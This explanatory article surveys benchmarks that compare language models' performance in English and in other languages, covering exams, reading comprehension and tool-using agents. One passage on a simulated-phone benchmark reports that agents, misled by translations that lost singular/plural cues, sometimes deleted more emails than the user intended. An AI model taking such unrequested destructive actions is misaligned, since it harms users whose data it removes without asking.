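In the dialogue games, GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English. Results on other tasks, published between 2025 and late 2026, vary much more. Some models answer exam questions better in the original language than in English translation, while one model handled most voice commands correctly in English but failed on more than 90% in Amharic.

### Exam questions from 86 countries

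*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, taken from school and university exams, professional certificates, and licence tests such as driving exams. About 78% of the questions were previously unpublished, so models are less likely to have memorised them. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers asked every question in its original language and in an English translation by GPT-5.5.

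GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by how the answer depends on place. "Region-agnostic" questions have the same answer everywhere, as in maths or anatomy. "Region-conditional" questions have different answers in different countries, such as the speed limit or the voting age. The other questions are about one place and have a fixed answer. The researchers call them "region-anchored" if major English-language reference works record the answer, as with a capital city or a war, and "region-embedded" if people would usually need local sources to find it, as with folk customs or a regional dish.

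The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the original language and in English, averaged over the languages.

| Model | All questions: original / English | Region-agnostic: original / English | Region-embedded: original / English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 / 71.2 | 81.1 / 75.5 | 75.2 / 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 / 71.3 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 72.5 / 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 / 70.2 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 67.0 / 60.8 |
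| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 / 64.7 | 70.9 / 72.1 | 57.0 / 51.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 58.3 / 59.1 | 64.0 / 68.8 | 43.0 / 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 / 59.2 | 56.7 / 66.8 | 45.3 / 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 / 47.0 | 37.5 / 53.8 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

All four commercial models scored higher in the original languages than in English, by 3 to 9 points. Nearly all the open-weight models scored higher in English. Llama 3.1 8B scored 22 points above guessing in English but less than 10 points above it in the original languages.

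A model may recall a local fact more reliably when the question uses the words in which it learned the fact. That would help a strong model in the original language, but a weak model would lose more by misreading the question than it gained from better recall.

Translation into English may also have damaged some of the questions, and nobody checked all of the translations. For example, a question that asks which of four Polish words is misspelled has no answer in English. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions, about one in eight.

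Local knowledge should not matter for the region-agnostic questions, yet Gemini still scored 5.6 points lower on them in English, which suggests that translation explains at least part of the loss. On region-embedded questions, it lost 11.9 points. The extra 6.3 points could come from better recall in the original language or from local terms that translate badly, and the study can't separate the two.

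The English version is a slightly worse test, probably for every model, so Gemini's higher score in the original languages does not show that it understands them better than English. It also means the open-weight models' true gaps are likely to be larger than those in the table.

#### Local facts

Every model did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, by an average of 14.5 points for the commercial models and 14.4 for the open-weight ones. The drop also appears in English, where Gemini went from 81.7% to 63.3%, so better language skills would not be enough to fix it.

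The size of the drop depends on how GPT-5.5 sorted the questions. It had to judge whether English-language sources record each fact, and it may have labeled some facts local because it could not recall them. The local questions would then be hard for similar models because of how they were chosen. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 questions agreed with GPT-5.5 about 80% of the time, so the categories are reasonable but imprecise.

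For some questions, the models appear to have no useful knowledge in any language. Romanou and colleagues looked for questions about local places on which 23 models together did no better than guessing in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6% of the questions about local places overall, 34% of those from Ghana and 30% of those from Nigeria. On about half of these questions from each of the two countries, the models gave significantly fewer correct answers than guessing would produce. A widespread misconception or a wrong answer key could cause that.

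#### Larger models

Larger open-weight models scored higher on the region-agnostic questions, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original languages shrinks with size. In the raw scores, though, the largest model had the smallest gap in four of the five model families tested in more than one size. Gemma 3's gap, for example, fell from 9.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 4.0 at 27 billion. The fifth family, Apertus, had a gap of 9.2 points at both 8 and 70 billion.

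The statistical analysis also included much smaller models, some with fewer than a billion parameters. A model that guesses in both languages shows no gap, so including these models could hide a real narrowing among larger ones. The estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with either a clear narrowing or a slight widening.

#### Choosing a model for one language

The overall ranking of models is a good guide to their ranking in most languages. In the typical language, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score in 55 of the 91 languages, and it trailed the winner by a statistically significant margin in only 8 of the other 36.

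Some of the exceptions are probably accidents. In Tangale, a Nigerian language, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.1% and Gemini scored 25.3%, on 273 questions. In Oromo, which has tens of millions of speakers, the best score was 27.0%, barely above guessing. The best score in Galician was only 31.7%. Galician is very close to Portuguese, which models handle well, so the Galician questions or answer key are probably faulty.

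The researchers also warn against using the scores to compare languages, because each language has different exams. GPT-5.5 got 94.8% in Turkish, and Gemini got 46.3% in Ga, a language of Ghana. Much of that difference may be because Gemini is worse at Ga, but the Ga exams may also be harder.

INCLUDE-2.0 covers 32 African languages. *AfroBench* (2023) covers 64 and tests a wider range of abilities, with 15 tasks that include maths, knowledge questions and sorting texts into categories. It also compares general language models with smaller models built for a single task, which matters to a developer who only needs to sort news stories in Hausa. Its tasks come from 22 datasets, each with its own set of languages, so an average over all of them combines results from different languages and tasks.

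### Reading in another language and answering in English

A study can avoid the problem of unequal exams by changing only the language of the text that a model reads. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) did this with human-translated articles published by Jehovah's Witnesses. The full collection has 559 articles in 18 languages, including English, Portuguese, Basque, Swahili and Fon, a language of Benin. The main test used 150 of the articles. Each model read an article in one language, but the questions and the model's answers were always in English, so poor writing in Swahili could not lower a score.

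The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averages the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, using an average that stays low if either share is low. If the reference is "shortage of clean water" and the model writes "not enough clean water", the two answers mean the same thing but have only two of their four words in common, so the score is 0.5.

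Five models from 2026 averaged 0.456 when they read English and 0.395 when they read Portuguese, a loss of 0.061. Across the 16 other languages, their average loss relative to English was 0.077. On average, they therefore scored 0.016 lower in those languages than in Portuguese, a language with plenty of text.

Much of the loss in Portuguese may come from the scoring. The reference answers are based on the English articles, so a model that reads the English can reuse their exact words, while a model that reads Portuguese has to find its own. Consistent with this, the gap was 0.242 for questions that ask for a fact stated in the text, where exact words matter most, and 0.044 for questions about the article's purpose.

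The loss affects more than wording. People compared pairs of answers from the same model without knowing which language the model had been given, and they preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language in 85 of 138 clear choices (62%). Raters often disagreed when they scored answers one at a time, so the human evidence supports the direction of the gap more than its size.

The average of 0.016 also covers large differences between languages. Compared with Portuguese, the models did better in Swahili by 0.016, but worse in Ayacucho Quechua by 0.059, in Aymara by 0.048 and in Fon by 0.043.

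Even these figures overstate how well the models read Fon. Da Silva and Eicher also had four of the models answer 36 questions without the article, and the models scored 0.285 from general knowledge and guesswork. Giving them the article raised the score by 0.147 in English, about 0.09 in Portuguese or Swahili, and 0.006 in Fon. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models got almost nothing from reading Fon and that most of their score came from what they could answer without the article.

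The subject of the articles may also have made the test easier, because Jehovah's Witnesses' publications make up much of the web text in some small languages. When three of the models answered questions about the FLORES-200 sentences instead, the gap was 0.156, compared with 0.126 for the same type of question in the main test. This is only weak evidence that the subject mattered, because the two tests also differ in other ways, including text length and the number of models.

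The gap ranged from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.063 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5. But Claude Sonnet 5 also had the highest English score, 0.489. Subtracting its gap leaves 0.388 in the other languages, slightly above the five-model average of 0.378. Choosing a model by its gap alone would therefore have ruled out one that was better than average in those languages.

### Kazakh and Mongolian

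A small test in Kazakh and Mongolian shows how much one model can distort an average. For *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) wrote 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Thirty were about general facts, reasoning and technical subjects, and 20 were about Kazakh or Mongolian culture. Eight models wrote their own answers, so guessing would earn very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

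The models averaged 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian, so the gaps with English were 13.8 and 16.7 points. The results look very different across types of model.

| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |

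Aya Expanse, from Cohere, often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh. Without Aya Expanse, the average gap is 6.3 points in Kazakh and 8.0 in Mongolian. Beibitkhan treats the model's collapse as the failure of a model designed for more than 100 languages, but Cohere built Aya Expanse for 23, which don't include Kazakh or Mongolian. An earlier Aya model covered 101.

The five models in the first row lost only 4 to 5 points. Beibitkhan also told the models to translate each question into English, answer in English and translate the answer back. This raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, but slightly lowered those of the first five. There were too few questions for differences this small to mean much.

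### Using software in other languages

Many chatbots now work as agents, using software tools such as a calendar or a search engine to carry out a task in several steps. A model can understand a request in Hindi and still fail if it gives a tool a Hindi word where the tool requires an English one.

#### Single commands

*MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) turned 47,020 requests to voice assistants into a test in 52 languages. For each request, a model has to choose one of 55 functions and fill in its details. For "how large is alaska", it should choose a function that answers factual questions and enter the whole sentence as the query. A response counts as correct only if the function and every detail match the expected answer exactly.

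Amazon's Nova Premier had the highest average, 34.1%. It scored 57.4% in English and 6.8% in Amharic, a gap of about 51 points. Models chose the right function much more often than they filled in the details correctly. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right function 86.6% of the time on average, but only 27.1% of its calls were fully correct.

The scores also depend heavily on the instructions. When the researchers added a worked example and told the models to copy the user's words exactly, Nova Pro's average rose from 23.7% to 42.7%. Nova Premier improved by about the same amount in English and Amharic, so its gap between the two languages stayed at about 51 points.

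Scores in this test are not perfectly comparable across languages either. When given the worked example, Llama 3.1 405B scored higher in Thai than in any other language, including English. The Khmer part has only 53 requests. The models are also old, released between July 2023 and April 2025, and none of them reasons at length before answering. Current models would probably do much better, at least in English.

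*Lost in Execution* (2026) tested simple fixes in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, including translating part of the request, giving more explicit instructions, and translating the request before the tool call or the details after it. Each removed some types of error, but none consistently brought the models back to their English level. The paper concludes that much of the problem lies in the form of input that tools require, and not only in whether the model understands what the user wants.

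#### Tasks with many steps

Errors have more chances to occur when a task takes many steps. *MAPS* (2025) translated GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require an agent to search and use tools, into ten languages. The agent solved 47% in English and between 31% (Arabic) and 40% (Russian) in the other languages. On SWE-Bench, which asks an agent to fix faults in real software, it solved 31% in English and 28% to 33% in the other languages. The code is the same whatever language the user writes in, so the agent probably relied much less on the translated text.

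*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. A program translated the requests and the phone's contents into ten languages. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts. All seven models did worse outside English. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (8.8 points) and Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1), and largest for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model (18.4).

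The researchers, who work at Meta, attributed 55% of the gap to the models, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the program that checks the results. If those shares held for every model, the models' own failures would account for about 5 of Gemini's 8.8 points and 10 of Qwen's 18.4.

Some failures happened because the translation lost information. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian usually don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural, so an instruction to delete "the email" can look like a request to delete several. Three linguists who examined the results found that these lost cues caused the most serious cases of agents doing more than the user had asked. A person might also misunderstand such a request, but would be more likely to ask before deleting anything.

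Models did not always rank the same in English as in other languages. Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in English but lost to it in the other languages. Giving the models more time to reason hardly changed the gap.

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covered more languages, with 699 tasks in 23 languages. The tasks include ordering food, planning trips and handling customer-service requests. AI models translated the tasks and checked that they still worked, and people reviewed the faults the models found. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on one attempt in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. The low-resource group includes Burmese, Kazakh, Khmer and Tamil. The last column shows how many tokens each model read in those languages on one set of tasks, as a multiple of the number in English.

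| Model | High | Medium | Low | Tokens read, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 1.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 1.90 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 | 1.92 |

The share of tasks the models solved was 6 to 10 percentage points lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, a relative drop of 12% to 21%. The high-resource group consists of English and six other languages, so these averages don't show the gap between English and the low-resource languages.

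Translation quality probably accounts for some of the drop. On a five-point scale, the translations averaged 4.28 in the high-resource languages and 3.91 in the low-resource ones. But human experts scored the first group and GPT-5.6 scored the others, so the averages are not comparable. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and supplied the translation model, although Claude matched the best Qwen model in every group.

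The number of extra tokens the models used depended on the type of task. On food delivery and travel bookings, the models took about as many turns in low-resource languages as in English, and the extra tokens came mostly from longer text. In online shopping, they took up to 1.7 times as many turns and made up to 1.8 times as many tool calls. Kuang and colleagues suspect that searches in these languages often missed the right products, so the models had to search again.

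### Where the gap is small, large or unknown

Companies' reports are little help in comparing models across languages, since about a third of the reports that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited included no multilingual results. According to Caciolai and colleagues, companies that test agents in languages other than English mostly use translated knowledge questions such as Global-MMLU. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, includes no multilingual results.

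The table therefore uses independent tests. Unless otherwise noted, each cell gives the number of points models lost compared with English. "Unknown" means none of these tests covers the case. Differences between rows partly reflect how hard each test is, so the two columns of models are easier to compare than the rows.

| Task | Languages | Commercial models | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
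| School maths, corrected MGSM | French, Bengali, Swahili | About 1 or less | 2 to 18 |
| Local exam questions, INCLUDE-2.0 | 91 languages, average | Scored 3 to 9 higher than in English translation | From 3 higher to 12 lower |
| General and cultural questions | Kazakh, Mongolian | 4 to 5, in a group that includes open-weight Llama 4 | 12 to 16 for Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, 67 to 78 for Aya Expanse |
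| Reading an article, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 16 languages, mostly with little text | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.08 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Dialogue games | Irish | 7 to 8 | 15 to 38 |
| Phone tasks with many steps | Ten languages, average | About 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 18 |
| Orders, bookings and planning | Eight low-resource languages | 6 to 10 below high-resource languages | Unknown |
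| Single voice commands, models up to April 2025 | Amharic | 51 for Nova Premier | 34 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Spoken conversation | Languages with little text | Unknown | Unknown |
| Any task | Most of the world's languages, including nearly all of Oceania's | Unknown | Unknown |
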